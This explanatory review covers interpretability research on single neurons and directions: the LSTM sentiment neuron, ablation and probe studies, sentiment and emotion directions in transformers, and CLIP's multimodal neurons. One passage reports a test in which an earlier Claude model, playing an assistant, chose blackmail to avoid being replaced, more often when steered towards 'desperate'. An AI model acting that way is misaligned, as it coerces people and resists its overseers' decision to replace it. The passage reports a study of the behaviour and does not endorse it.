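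The size of the effect is unknown because the researchers did not generate a large number of reviews and count how many had the intended sentiment. They also printed no samples from the unclamped model for comparison and did not try clamping other units.

### Why sentiment might settle in one unit

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the model had learned sentiment so cleanly, but offered two partial explanations. The first is that sentiment helps to predict the text of a review. After several complaints, "I would not" is more likely to continue with "recommend" than with "hesitate". A model that tracks the writer's opinion will therefore make fewer errors in predicting text, which is its only task.

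That explains why the model learned sentiment, but not why one unit tracks it so well. The second explanation is that the gates act on each cell separately. Suppose a network stored sentiment as the sum of two cells, each at 0.5. If one forget gate stays at 1 while the other drops to 0.5 for three bytes, the second cell falls to about 0.06 and the sum drops from 1 to 0.56. Storing the value in one cell avoids this because only one forget gate has to stay open. Karpathy and colleagues had found some cells in their own networks whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, so LSTMs do learn cells that can hold a value for long periods.

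The argument makes it plausible that a single cell would encode a concept, but it doesn't rule out that several cells each encode the same one.

### The claim that one number holds almost all the sentiment

Radford and colleagues inferred from the small gap between 92.30% and 92.88% that almost all the model's information about sentiment was in "the very compact form of a single scalar", or one number. OpenAI wrote that the neuron "contains almost all of the sentiment signal". The most natural of the three readings here is exclusivity, that the information is in this unit and not in the others.

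But the gap would be just as small if other units duplicated the information, and the L1 penalty would hide those units. The figure of 92.88% may also understate how much sentiment information the model held, because it measures only what a linear probe could extract from the final cell states. A more flexible classifier, or one that also used the states from earlier in the review, might have found more, and the single unit's share of the total would then be smaller.

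Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever released the trained model's weights in *Code for Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, so other researchers could check the claim. Donnelly and Roegiest later used the model to test how well a probe could do without the sentiment neuron.

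## What happened when the sentiment neuron was removed

In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest trained probes with and without the sentiment neuron to test whether the model's other 4,095 units held the same information. The probes used the model's final cell states, as in the original study.

### Probes with and without the neuron

The tests used sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, customer reviews from Amazon and full-length reviews from IMDB. Donnelly and Roegiest shuffled and split each of the four collections themselves, so their figures differ slightly from the original figures.

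| Units available to the probe | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | Rotten Tomatoes | Amazon | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron lowered scores by at most 0.66 percentage points. On all four collections, the rest of the layer scored higher than the neuron alone. These results contradict the claim that the neuron contained almost all of the sentiment signal, if the claim means that little of the signal was elsewhere.

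Donnelly and Roegiest also suggested that the neuron made the probe worse on the Treebank, because accuracy rose by 0.11 points without it. This is weak evidence, because when they deleted each of the other units in turn, the largest rise, to 92.15%, came from deleting a unit that, used alone, was barely better than guessing. Such small changes probably reflect chance differences in how the probe fits the data.

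They then trained a separate probe on each unit and found that some other units predicted sentiment about as well as the sentiment neuron. An L1 penalty can hide this kind of duplication.

### A hundred random units against one

In another experiment, Donnelly and Roegiest trained 1,000 probes, each on 100 random units. Most were more accurate than the sentiment neuron, which fell in the lower tail of their scores. Including the neuron in some probes can't explain this result, because a random set of 100 of the 4,096 units contains it only about 2.4% of the time.

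But the comparison favored the 100-unit probe, which could fit a weight to each unit and add up many weak signals. Suppose each unit alone could tell positive from negative sentences only 55% of the time, and its values were normally distributed, with errors independent of the other units' errors. A probe that added up all 100 would be right about 90% of the time, compared with 88.52% for the sentiment neuron on the Treebank. Real units carry overlapping information, so they would have to be somewhat more accurate than 55%, but none would need to be nearly as accurate as the sentiment neuron.

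The experiment therefore shows that information about sentiment is widespread in the layer, but not that the sentiment neuron is ordinary. A fairer test of whether it is ordinary would compare it with other single numbers, either individual units or random directions with fixed weights. Donnelly and Roegiest compared it with individual units but did not report a comparison with random directions.

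They also deleted units cumulatively, starting with those with the highest weights in the full probe. Accuracy didn't fall to the sentiment neuron's level until only about 100 units were left. They don't specify whether they ranked units by signed or absolute weights. If they used signed weights, the last 100 units would have included those with large negative weights, which can be as informative as those with large positive ones.

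### Enough for a probe, but not necessary

One unit can be enough to classify reviews well even though a probe can do without it, because the neuron and the rest of the layer can each hold much the same information. Accuracy on IMDB was 91.46% with the neuron alone and 91.77% with only the other units. If their errors had been independent and their scores bell-shaped, a probe that combined them would have reached about 97%. It reached only 92.28%, so the two must hold heavily overlapping information or fail on the same difficult reviews.

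Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron only from the recorded states, after the intact model had read the whole text. The other units may therefore have received their information about sentiment from the neuron itself, because in an LSTM the units' outputs at one byte feed into the updates of all the units at the next. To test whether the other units track sentiment independently, researchers would have to hold the neuron at its average value while the model reads, then train a probe on the other units.

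Donnelly and Roegiest concluded that the neuron was not necessary for effective classification. This is correct for a probe retrained without the neuron, but not necessarily for the language model itself. They compared their result to DeepMind's finding that selective neurons matter little to an image network's overall accuracy, but DeepMind had removed neurons from the running network.

### The effect of the last word

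The original method reads the cell states only at the end of a text. To test how much the ending matters, Donnelly and Roegiest added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of every test example. They compared probes that used the final states with probes that used each unit's average over the whole text.

| Test texts | Words added | Probe on final states | Probe on average states |
|---|---|---|---|
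| Treebank sentences | None | 91.76% | 88.03% |
| Treebank sentences | "Wonderful" | 52.17% | 89.13% |
| Treebank sentences | "Terrible" | 72.16% | 89.02% |
| IMDB reviews | None | 92.28% | 92.82% |
| IMDB reviews | One positive word | 91.16% | 92.87% |
| IMDB reviews | Ten positive words | 50.30% | 89.73% |
| IMDB reviews | Ten negative words | 53.17% | 92.68% |

About half of the Treebank sentences are positive, so 52% accuracy is close to what a probe would get by labeling every sentence positive. One word added at the end had outweighed the rest of the sentence. IMDB reviews are roughly ten times as long, and it took ten added words to have a similar effect.

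These probes used all 4,096 units, so the experiment doesn't measure how much the sentiment neuron's value changed. It probably changed a lot, since single words had shifted it sharply in the original study. An extra "Wonderful" is also evidence about the writer's opinion, and a person might hesitate over a harshly negative sentence that ended with it. But it is a mistake to treat the neuron's last value as a measure of the whole text's sentiment.

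The neuron also stood out less when the probe used averages, because more units had large weights. A reader who had seen only that probe might not have singled out one neuron.

### The same kind of unit in other training runs

Donnelly and Roegiest trained their own copy of the model and again found one unit with a much larger weight than the others. NVIDIA had also found one when it reproduced the model. This kind of training therefore regularly produces such a unit, although the reproductions don't show whether a different architecture or other kinds of text would also produce one.

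In both reproductions, the unit had the opposite sign from the original, so its value was low for praise and high for complaints. This difference doesn't matter, because reversing the sign of a cell's value, along with the weights that write to it and read from it, leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Training should therefore produce either sign equally often.

### Removing units from a running model

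No published study seems to have removed the sentiment neuron from the running model and measured the effect on its predictions or generated text. The closest work, *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019), repeats the clamping experiment. It describes fixing the neuron at 1 or −1 so that a model with 4,096 units generates fake reviews with a chosen sentiment. This has the same limitations as the original experiment.

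*Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) used a removal test that would suit the sentiment neuron. The researchers removed groups of units from a running LSTM that predicts words, measured the change in the probability it gave to the correct next word, and compared this with the effect of removing random units. They measured the change over all words and also at the ends of sentences, because some units might matter mainly where the prediction depends on much earlier text.

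An average over all bytes could hide most of the damage from removing the sentiment neuron. If removal raised the model's loss by half a bit on one byte in a hundred, the average would only worsen from 1.12 to 1.125 bits per byte. Researchers would need to look separately at places where the writer's opinion helps to predict the next word, such as after "I would not".

Lakretz and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied how another LSTM matches a verb to a distant subject. In "The keys to the old cabinet are", for example, the verb must agree with "keys" although the nearest noun is singular. According to the review *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), they set each unit to zero in turn while the model ran and measured how well it still handled such sentences. They found two units that track whether the subject is singular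 or plural, and removing these units damaged long-distance agreement.

The two number units depend on other units. Lakretz and colleagues found one that follows the structure of the sentence and appears to signal when the number units should store and release information. Many other units use a cruder rule based on the distance between words. If one long-distance agreement sits inside another, the number units are already in use for the outer one, so the model has to use the cruder units for the inner one. They are a poor backup, because nouns between the subject and the verb can then cause errors.

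The two studies ran different tests, so their results don't show that the number units matter more than the sentiment neuron. A new probe trained without the number units might still have detected whether the subject was singular or plural, and removing the sentiment neuron from the running model might have a large effect.

If removing the neuron had no effect, that result would be hard to interpret. Antverg and Belinkov removed neurons from language models while they were running, following rankings produced by probes. In most settings, they could remove at least 200 neurons from a layer without increasing the model's error rate. Sometimes, starting with the lowest-ranked neurons did more of the intended damage than starting with the highest-ranked ones. When they changed the neurons' values instead of removing them, the highest-ranked neurons had the largest effect. A neuron can therefore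 seem irrelevant when it is removed, even though changing its value in another way affects the output.

### From a neuron to a direction in transformers

Most later language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or part of a word), and every layer adds to those numbers. Unlike an LSTM, a transformer doesn't have to compress everything it has read into one running state, because it can look back at earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention.

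In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used five methods to search the residual stream for sentiment. The simplest method was to average the stream over positive adjectives and subtract its average over negative ones. The result is a direction, a list with one weight for each number in the stream. In GPT-2 small, a small language model, the five methods produced similar directions. Their cosine similarities ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 for a random direction. A cosine similarity of 1 means that two directions are identical.

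The sentiment directions put weight on many numbers in the residual stream. The sentiment neuron is a special case, a direction that puts all its weight on one unit. The architecture probably explains why sentiment lined up with one unit in the LSTM but not in these transformers. An LSTM's gates act on each cell separately, whereas almost nothing in a transformer acts separately on each number in the residual stream. Rotating the stream, along with the weights that read from it and write to it, would barely change the model's output, so little in training favors putting sentiment on one number.

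Tigges and colleagues also removed the sentiment direction from the language model Pythia-2.8b as it ran, by fixing the value along that direction at its average for every token and layer. They tested only Treebank sentences that contained a comma and that the model had classified correctly, so its accuracy started at 100%. Removing the direction lowered accuracy to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing random directions lowered it by less than one percentage point.

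*Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024) added a test on 2,000 IMDB reviews that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy in this test fell from 100% to 57%. In both versions of the paper, removing the direction only at commas lowered accuracy on the Treebank to 82%. A comma expresses no opinion, so the model seems to store a summary of the preceding words there.

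This is much better evidence of a causal role than anyone has for the sentiment neuron, but the intervention was also much larger than removing a single unit once. The size of the effect also depends on how researchers choose the direction. For the removal tests, Tigges and colleagues used a method that searches for the direction with the greatest influence on the model's answers. In a related test on a smaller model, they swapped the values along a direction between positive and negative phrases. The direction found by that method reversed 53.5% of the answers, compared with 15 to 17% for two directions found without such a search and 0.6% for random directions. Overfitting is unlikely to explain the result, because they chose the direction using simple artificial sentences and tested it on real reviews.

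The direction also responds to words with pleasant or unpleasant associations, even when the writer isn't expressing an opinion. In ordinary text, words such as "migraine", "remission" and "Disney" had markedly high or low values, while most words in the middle of the range were neutral.

Individual neurons in a transformer's feed-forward layers can still contribute to its representation of sentiment, because each adds to the residual stream along its own fixed direction. Tigges and colleagues found a few neurons in GPT-2 small whose directions were unusually closely aligned with the sentiment direction. One fired on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "would not hesitate", and another on "but" after "not bad". These neurons are much narrower than the LSTM's sentiment neuron, and the examples are anecdotal. Tigges and colleagues did not test whether any single feed-forward neuron could classify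 reviews well.

### Emotion neurons and emotion directions

Recent research on emotions has found a similar division between neurons and directions. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified directions for six emotions in a LLaMA model with three billion weights, then ranked the neurons by how much they contributed to each direction. Setting the top two to four neurons in each of the model's 28 layers to zero, or 56 to 112 neurons in total, sharply reduced the strength of the emotion in the residual stream, while removing random neurons had little effect. The test is partly circular, because they chose the neurons for writing to the emotion direction and then measured activity along that same direction, not the emotion in the generated text.

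In a more direct test of control, Wang and colleagues strengthened a selected set of neurons and attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens), and the model expressed the intended emotion 99.65% of the time without being instructed to. But the set had about 560 components, so the result doesn't support a single neuron for each emotion. They also describe a 2025 study by Lee and others in which masking "emotion neurons" had inconsistent or trivial effects on emotion recognition. By contrast, *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that switching off selected groups of neurons impaired emotion recognition in models that process speech.

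In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) tested how emotions relate to sentiment in two small Qwen models. They found directions for eight emotions, including joy and fear, and measured how much of the sentiment direction lay in the space those directions span. The share was 41 to 67%, compared with about 1% or less for random spaces of the same size. Removing the emotion space from one layer lowered accuracy on tweets by more than nine percentage points in both models, whereas removing a random space lowered it by less than one.

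However, removing the emotion space also changed the activations much more than removing a random space did. When Khan and colleagues scaled down the removal to make both changes equally large, removing the emotion space reduced performance by only 2.4 points more than removing a random space in the smaller model and 1.1 points more in the larger one. On film reviews, the extra loss was under one point, and they could not rule out chance after correcting for the number of comparisons. Tigges and colleagues did not report matching the size of the changes, so size may explain part of the difference between their sentiment direction and random directions.

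*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) studied 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model generated 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that emotion. The researchers averaged the residual stream over these stories, subtracted the average for all the emotions, and removed patterns that were also common in neutral text. This gave each emotion its own direction. The directions varied most along an axis from unpleasant to pleasant emotions, which accounted for 26% of their variation and correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of pleasantness.

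That axis resembles sentiment, but it can't explain all the effects of the emotion directions. In one test, an earlier version of the model played an assistant that could use blackmail to avoid being replaced. It normally chose blackmail in 22% of trials. The rate rose to 72% when the researchers added a small amount of the "desperate" direction and fell to zero when they added the same amount of "calm". Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, although the two are at opposite ends of the pleasantness axis. Adding a direction is closer to clamping a neuron than to removing it, so these results don't show how much the model depends on each direction.

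Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the directions mostly reflected the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming words. They found no good evidence of a signal that continuously tracked one character's mood. A transformer can retrieve an earlier emotion through attention when it becomes relevant again. Radford and colleagues' LSTM could not do this, so a lasting record of sentiment in its cells would have been more useful to it.

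## CLIP's person and concept neurons: what makes them fire

OpenAI's CLIP learned from pictures and text together, unlike the networks that contained the cat neuron (trained only on pictures) and the sentiment neuron (trained only on text). In March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced CLIP, Goh and colleagues reported that it had neurons for particular people, regions, emotions, holidays and brands. Many of these neurons responded to both photographs and written words.

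### An image network that learned to read

CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which OpenAI trained together on 400 million pictures from the internet and their captions. Each network turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. Training adjusts both networks so that a picture and its own caption get similar vectors, while mismatched pairs get dissimilar ones. The measure is cosine similarity, which Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, define as

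similarity = (image vector · caption vector) / (length of image vector × length of caption vector)

The dot means multiplying the corresponding numbers in the two vectors and adding the results. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

In the Fortune article *Researchers are peering inside computer brains. What they’ve found will surprise you*, Kahn (2021) wrote that CLIP learned to predict which of 32,768 pieces of text belonged to a picture. If the picture shows a politician at a microphone, recognizing the politician helps, and so does reading any words in the picture, such as a name on a banner.

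Goh and colleagues studied only the image network. They examined the last convolutional layer in four versions of CLIP, mainly the mid-sized RN50-x4, which has 2,560 neurons in that layer. When they report that a neuron responds to text, they mean text inside a picture. They were less interested in whether a neuron also matched the text network's output, because training directly rewards that kind of match.

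### The Spider-Man neuron

Gabriel Goh and Michael Petrov discovered the Spider-Man neuron while looking through pictures that strongly activated CLIP's neurons. It fires for photographs of spiders and people in Spider-Man costumes, for comics and spider-themed icons, and for a picture of the word "spider". It also fires for other heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics. By comparison, a neuron that detects people in InceptionV1, an older image classifier, fires for photographs of faces but does not respond significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

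The examples are good evidence that the Spider-Man neuron, the best known of those Goh and colleagues describe, responds to several forms of one subject. They don't show what share of its firings are related to Spider-Man or spiders, and Goh and colleagues don't report that figure.

Neurons like this one are difficult to study with ordinary feature visualization, which tends to blend the different forms into a meaningless picture or to show only one of them. The team therefore developed a version that steers the optimization towards a theme, such as faces or text. They first trained a linear probe on a lower layer to tell pictures of that theme from other pictures. The program then searched for the picture x that maximized

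f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

Here g(x) contains the lower layer's activations, f turns them into the activation of the neuron under study, and w contains the probe's weights. The gradient ∇f measures how much a small increase in each lower activation would raise the neuron's activation. Multiplying it by g(x), element by element, estimates how much each lower activation contributes. The second term therefore rewards pictures that activate the neuron through features typical of the theme.

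The method can produce a face, a logo and a piece of text for the same neuron. But a search steered towards text will probably produce letter-like shapes for many neurons, including some that rarely respond to text in practice. The team also tested responses to text more directly, by running pictures of English words through the network and recording which words activated each neuron most.

### Sampling a neuron's whole range

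Because top-activating examples cover only the upper end of a neuron's range, Goh and colleagues examined three neurons at every level of activation.

The team divided the range between a neuron's lowest and highest activation into equal intervals. They then ran pictures from the same source as the training data through the network until each interval contained a fixed number of them. This took millions of pictures because so few fell in the most extreme intervals. A person who could not see the activations sorted the sampled pictures into categories, and the team plotted each category's share of every interval.

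Hiding the activations prevents the labeller from counting an unclear picture as a match because the neuron fired strongly. But the team chose the categories with a hypothesis about the neuron in mind, and one of the paper's authors, Nick Cammarata, labelled more than 1,500 images for the three plots. The paper reports no second labeller, so readers can't tell how often another person would have disagreed with his labels.

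The plots show activation in standard deviations from zero. Values of 30 standard deviations occur because the activations of CLIP's neurons have distributions with much thicker tails than a normal distribution, which would practically never produce such a value.

### The Trump neuron

The team labelled about 650 images for the Trump neuron. More than 90% of the images with activations above 30 standard deviations were related to Donald Trump. The neuron responds strongly to photographs, caricatures and effigies of him, and to political symbols such as "Make America Great Again" hats. It responds more weakly to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

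Other subjects pushed the neuron's activation below zero, including the musician Eminem, the video game *Fortnite*, Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags. The team had not expected pictures about black and gay rights to have this effect, and their sample contained only four, so they searched Google Images for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten pictures for each phrase without looking at the activations. These pictures produced activations of roughly −3 to −6 standard deviations, so the pattern in the first four was not due to chance.

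These are the totals before the activation function sets negative values to zero. They show which subjects inhibit the neuron, but the next layer receives zero for a rainbow flag, as it does for any other picture with a negative total.

### Why the plots show precision and not recall

The 90% figure describes the neuron's strongest firings. It doesn't measure how many Trump pictures the neuron misses, because each interval contributes the same number of labelled images, however many images it contains in the full dataset. The invented numbers below, for ten million pictures of which 10,000 are related to Trump, show how many the neuron could miss despite that 90%.

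| Activation | All pictures | Trump pictures | Trump share of the interval | Share of all Trump pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 30 | 100 | 95 | 95% | 1% |
| 5 to 30 | 100,000 | 4,905 | 5% | 49% |
| Below 5 | 9,899,900 | 5,000 | 0.05% | 50% |

The plots show only the second column from the right. In this example, half of the Trump pictures barely activate the neuron, but other pictures outnumber them so heavily that a sample of 50 from the bottom row would probably contain none. The plot would look excellent at the top and show no misses at the bottom. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that misses for a rare category are hard to see because other pictures far outnumber them near zero activation.

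Precision also depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 5, only about 5% of the neuron's firings in this example would be correct. Precision reaches 95% only at a cut-off that misses 99% of the Trump pictures.

To address recall, the team also selected photographs by subject rather than by how strongly they activated the neuron. They searched Google Images for 11 well-known people "giving a speech at a microphone" and measured the neuron's response to each person's photographs. The typical response broadly followed how closely people associate each person with Trump, whom the team described as the "tallest peak" in a landscape of associations. But they removed photographs that did not show the face clearly, and reported the median and spread for each person, so the test gives no recall figure for Trump pictures in general, many of which are less clear or show no face.

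### A neuron whose meaning changes with its strength

The team labelled more than 400 images for what they call the East Africa neuron. The strongest activations came from flags, country names and other national associations, such as maps and television networks. Medium activations came mostly from images related to ethnicity, specifically people of African descent. The word that activated the neuron most was "Ghana", a West African country, so the neuron's name may not fit even its strongest responses.

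Goh and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects the strength of the evidence. A person's appearance is a weak clue to where a picture comes from but is available in every picture of people, while a flag is a strong clue but much rarer. If they are right, the neuron adds up the evidence for a region, counting both people's appearance and flags.

The explanation is plausible, but a label based on the strongest examples would still misdescribe most of what the neuron does. The number of pictures falls roughly exponentially as activation rises. If it fell by a factor of ten for every five standard deviations, there would be 900 pictures between 10 and 15 standard deviations for each one above 25. When the neuron fired on an ordinary picture, it would usually be responding to people's appearance, even though its top examples are flags and names.

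The third plot covers a "mental illness" neuron, which fired most strongly for words such as "depression" and "psychology" and for other images of negative mental states. At low and medium activations, it responded to common negative emotions such as sadness. Again, the label best fits the strongest activations, but the weaker responses are closer in meaning to the strong ones than they are for the East Africa neuron.

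### A census of 50 neurons

The researchers checked a sample of 50 neurons and sorted them into three groups to estimate what the rest of the layer is like, since the three neurons chosen for close study can't show that.

| Judgement | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 38 | 76% |
| Polysemantic, but with parts they could interpret | 9 | 18% |
| Not yet understood | 3 | 6% |

They give a 95% confidence interval of 64 to 88% for the interpretable share, which follows from the standard formula:

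0.76 ± 1.96 × √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50) = 0.76 ± 0.12

The interval accounts for chance in drawing 50 neurons from thousands, provided that the draw was random, which the paper doesn't specify. It doesn't account for the researchers' judgement in classifying them. If someone stricter moved eight of the 38 neurons to another group, the share would fall to 60%, outside the interval. The paper doesn't give the criteria for calling a neuron interpretable, and the people who applied the label had developed the tools and knew what they hoped to find.

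Goh and colleagues' estimate of how many neurons represent regions of the world depends on the definition. For 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer, the five words that activated each neuron most were all geographic. The share was about 4% under a fairly conservative definition that also included indirect associations, such as "hockey" for Canada, and as much as 8% under a more liberal one.

The census is therefore reasonable evidence that the researchers could find a theme in most neurons of this layer, but not that most neurons respond only to their theme. Even the Trump and East Africa neurons, among the paper's clearest examples, also respond to other things. Single neurons seemed easier to interpret than random directions, but the researchers describe this as their "qualitative experience" and report no measurements.

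### Tests with volunteers

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used paid volunteers instead of experts to judge neurons. They randomly selected 84 neurons from each of nine image models, including a CLIP model based on ResNet-50. For each neuron, thirty volunteers saw images that activated it strongly and images that activated it weakly, then predicted which of two new images would activate it more.

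When the two new pictures came from the extremes of the neuron's range, volunteers chose correctly about 80% of the time for all the models, compared with 50% for guessing. If people understood some neurons and guessed on the rest, they understood about 60% of the cases. CLIP's neurons were not clearly easier to understand than those of an ordinary ResNet-50. But the sample covered many layers, and CLIP's later layers were much easier to interpret than its early ones, so the average probably understates how well people would do on the layer that Goh's team studied.

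Zimmermann and colleagues then made the task for the two ResNet-50 models slightly harder by taking the strongly activating picture from the 99th percentile of the neuron's range instead of the top. The volunteers' accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th percentile. Neurons they had understood well at the extremes did not necessarily remain understandable. Many neurons may resemble the East Africa neuron, whose top examples are a poor guide to its ordinary firing, or weaker examples of the same theme may be harder to recognize.

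Even the score of 80% may overstate how well people understood the neurons. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two of the other models but replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of each neuron's range, which reveal little about the neuron. Volunteers still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could partly succeed by working out what the neuron did not respond to. No one has measured this baseline for CLIP, so it is unclear how much of its score reflects understanding.

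Colin and colleagues also designed a test without this shortcut. Volunteers clicked on the part of a new picture where they expected a feature to appear. On a scale where 50 is chance, a transformer version of CLIP scored 79.7, compared with 86 for a network of similar size trained on labelled pictures. The features came from sparse autoencoders, not single neurons, so the result doesn't directly test the 2021 claims. But it counts against the idea that learning from captions makes a network's concepts unusually clear to people.

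### The authors' caveats and the publicity

Goh and colleagues themselves pointed out that the vast majority of people CLIP can recognize have no neuron of their own and are represented by combinations of neurons. The Trump neuron, for example, helps represent Pence. Jennifer Aniston has no neuron of her own, but the neuron for the television series *Friends* also fires for her.

CLIP models differ in which people they have neurons for, and this seems to depend on how often a person appears in the training data and how strongly the public reacts to them. Trump was the only person for whom the team found a neuron in every CLIP model. The data dated from 2019, and the team thought data from 2016 would probably also have produced a Hillary Clinton neuron. Region neurons vary between models too. Every model had a neuron for Australia, but some had none for the United Kingdom and seemed to represent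 it with a neuron for Europe.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" also objects to the name "grandmother neuron", because the neurons fire for associated things too. The Barack Obama neuron, for example, fires for Michelle Obama. It objects to "concept neuron", the term some neuroscientists use for the cells in human patients, because the name might encourage people to read too much into the artificial ones. It compares the neurons to topics instead, like the themes that language models learn from words that occur together. This is a weaker claim, because breakfast can belong to the topic "morning" without being an instance of it.

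A topic can also contain narrower subjects that the rest of the network processes differently. In a larger version of CLIP, Bu and Gandelsman found a neuron in the same layer that fired most strongly for pictures of butterflies. The next layer receives each neuron's output through many parallel parts called attention heads. Through one of these heads, the butterfly neuron contributed most for pictures of clothing with butterflies on it.

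OpenAI's publicity put more weight on the resemblance to the brain. In the announcement's summary, Goh and colleagues wrote of neurons that respond to "the same concept whether presented literally, symbolically, or conceptually". OpenAI said the Spider-Man neuron had a "remarkable resemblance" to the Halle Berry neuron and suggested that abstraction might be a mechanism common to artificial and natural vision. The announcement also described CLIP as organizing images into a "loose semantic collection of ideas", which is much closer to the paper's comparison with topics.

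Journalists mostly repeated the stronger version. Kahn reported that individual neurons "can encode a particular concept" and mentioned "grandmother" neurons, but also wrote that many CLIP neurons fired for several concepts. Kahn stated that the Halle Berry cell had fired when the patient heard her name, but in the 2005 study the patient saw it written. HotHardware's *OpenAI's Complex Visual AI System Tripped Up By Stray Text* claimed that the neurons "only fired for specific things", but the weaker responses to Pence and Bannon contradict this.

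Axios' *Seeing like an AI* (2021) reports Goh's estimate that most of CLIP's neurons show evidence of responding to several forms of a subject. The census does not establish this, because it counted neurons that the researchers could interpret, and those can include neurons that respond only to a colour or a style of drawing.

In *Deep Sparse Coding for Invariant Multimodal Halle Berry Neurons*, Kim, Hannan and Kenyon (2017) described artificial neurons that responded both to a person's face and to a picture of the person's printed name. Four years later, The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* called CLIP the first artificial network in which anyone had demonstrated such neurons. The 2017 network was much more limited than CLIP. It received the face and the name as two separate inputs and combined them in a shared layer, and the researchers had added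 pictures of Berry to the training data to make such a neuron more likely. CLIP's image network had to find and read words in ordinary pictures, and nobody selected its subjects in advance. Goh and colleagues had acknowledged that earlier models might contain similar neurons.

Some neuroscientists adopted the label that the CLIP paper had warned about. Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* that researchers had found "concept cells" in CLIP. Their co-author Leila Reddy had also co-written the 2005 study of human patients. The team compared brain scans of five people looking at 50 pictures with the activations of various models. As a group, models trained on more than one kind of input matched hippocampal activity better than models trained only on pictures or only on text. But the difference between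 CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50 was not significant, and the comparison used patterns across whole layers, so it can't show that any single CLIP neuron works like a cell in the brain.

In Feucht and Bau's course notes, Sheridan Feucht is more sceptical and finds the analogy with Halle Berry neurons "a little bit weird". CLIP needs high-level themes to match pictures with captions, so their presence is less surprising than the fact that some correspond to single neurons. Feucht adds that the brain findings are contentious, and that Gabriel Kreiman, another author of the 2005 study, has since come to doubt that line of work.

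In November 2024, Chris Olah, by then at Anthropic, described the Trump neuron in an interview. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, Olah said that Trump was the only person with a dedicated neuron in every network the team had examined. The paper makes this claim only about CLIP models. Fox Business' *AI developers discover 'Donald Trump neuron', expert says* presented the three-year-old result as a new discovery.

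The Daily Dot's *AI scientists found models are independently developing ‘Trump neurons’* (2024) says that a neuron of this kind lets a model abstract a concept "without having to check with other neurons first". Recording the Trump neuron alone can't test whether the model needs other neurons to do this, and the Trump neuron itself depends on many neurons in earlier layers.

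## CLIP's person and concept neurons: what they do in the model

Knowing what makes the Trump neuron fire doesn't show whether CLIP uses it to recognize Trump. Goh and colleagues gathered some evidence on how neurons in the same layer affect CLIP's answers, but they don't report removing a neuron and measuring what the model lost. Most of this evidence concerns objects and emotions rather than people.

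### A classifier with three neurons per category

Goh and colleagues trained a sparse linear probe to sort ImageNet pictures into 1,000 categories using the layer's 2,560 neurons. The probe used an average of three neurons per category, so it had about 3,000 weights, compared with 2.56 million if it had used every neuron for every category. The correct category was among its five best guesses for 56.4% of pictures, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. The team considered this accuracy poor by modern standards but was surprised that such a small classifier worked at all.

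Most of the neurons the probe used represented something broader than a single category. A bird neuron counted as evidence for bald eagles, magpies and albatrosses, and a string instrument neuron for guitars, violins and banjos. The probe therefore recognized a category by combining a few neurons, each of which also helped it recognize other categories.

The sparse probe is evidence about what a new classifier can identify from a few neurons, not about how CLIP itself classifies pictures. As with the sentiment neuron, the neurons that the probe left out might also hold enough information to identify the same category.

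### Emotion words as sums of neurons

CLIP itself classifies a picture by comparing it with captions. To find out which neurons matter for a given caption, Goh and colleagues approximated the comparison as

score = xᵀWt / (length of x × length of t)

Here x contains the activations of the image neurons, t is the caption's vector, and W is a fixed matrix. For each caption, Wt gives one weight per neuron. The approximation ignores where things are in the picture.

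The team calculated these weights for a list of emotion words, using captions such as "I am feeling bored". They then used sparse logistic regression to find the neurons that best distinguished each word from the others, and manually removed neurons that responded to bigrams (pairs of letters or words). The result for "bored" was relaxed + grumpy, for "jealous" it was success + grumpy, and for "surprised" it was celebration + shock.

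Suppose the weights for "bored" are 0.5 on the relaxed neuron and 0.4 on the grumpy neuron. A picture that activates them at 4 and 5 scores 0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4, before dividing by the lengths. A picture of a contented sunbather might activate only the relaxed neuron, and a picture of a furious face only the grumpy neuron, so each would score 2. CLIP can therefore recognize boredom without a boredom neuron, and it can reuse the grumpy neuron for jealousy.

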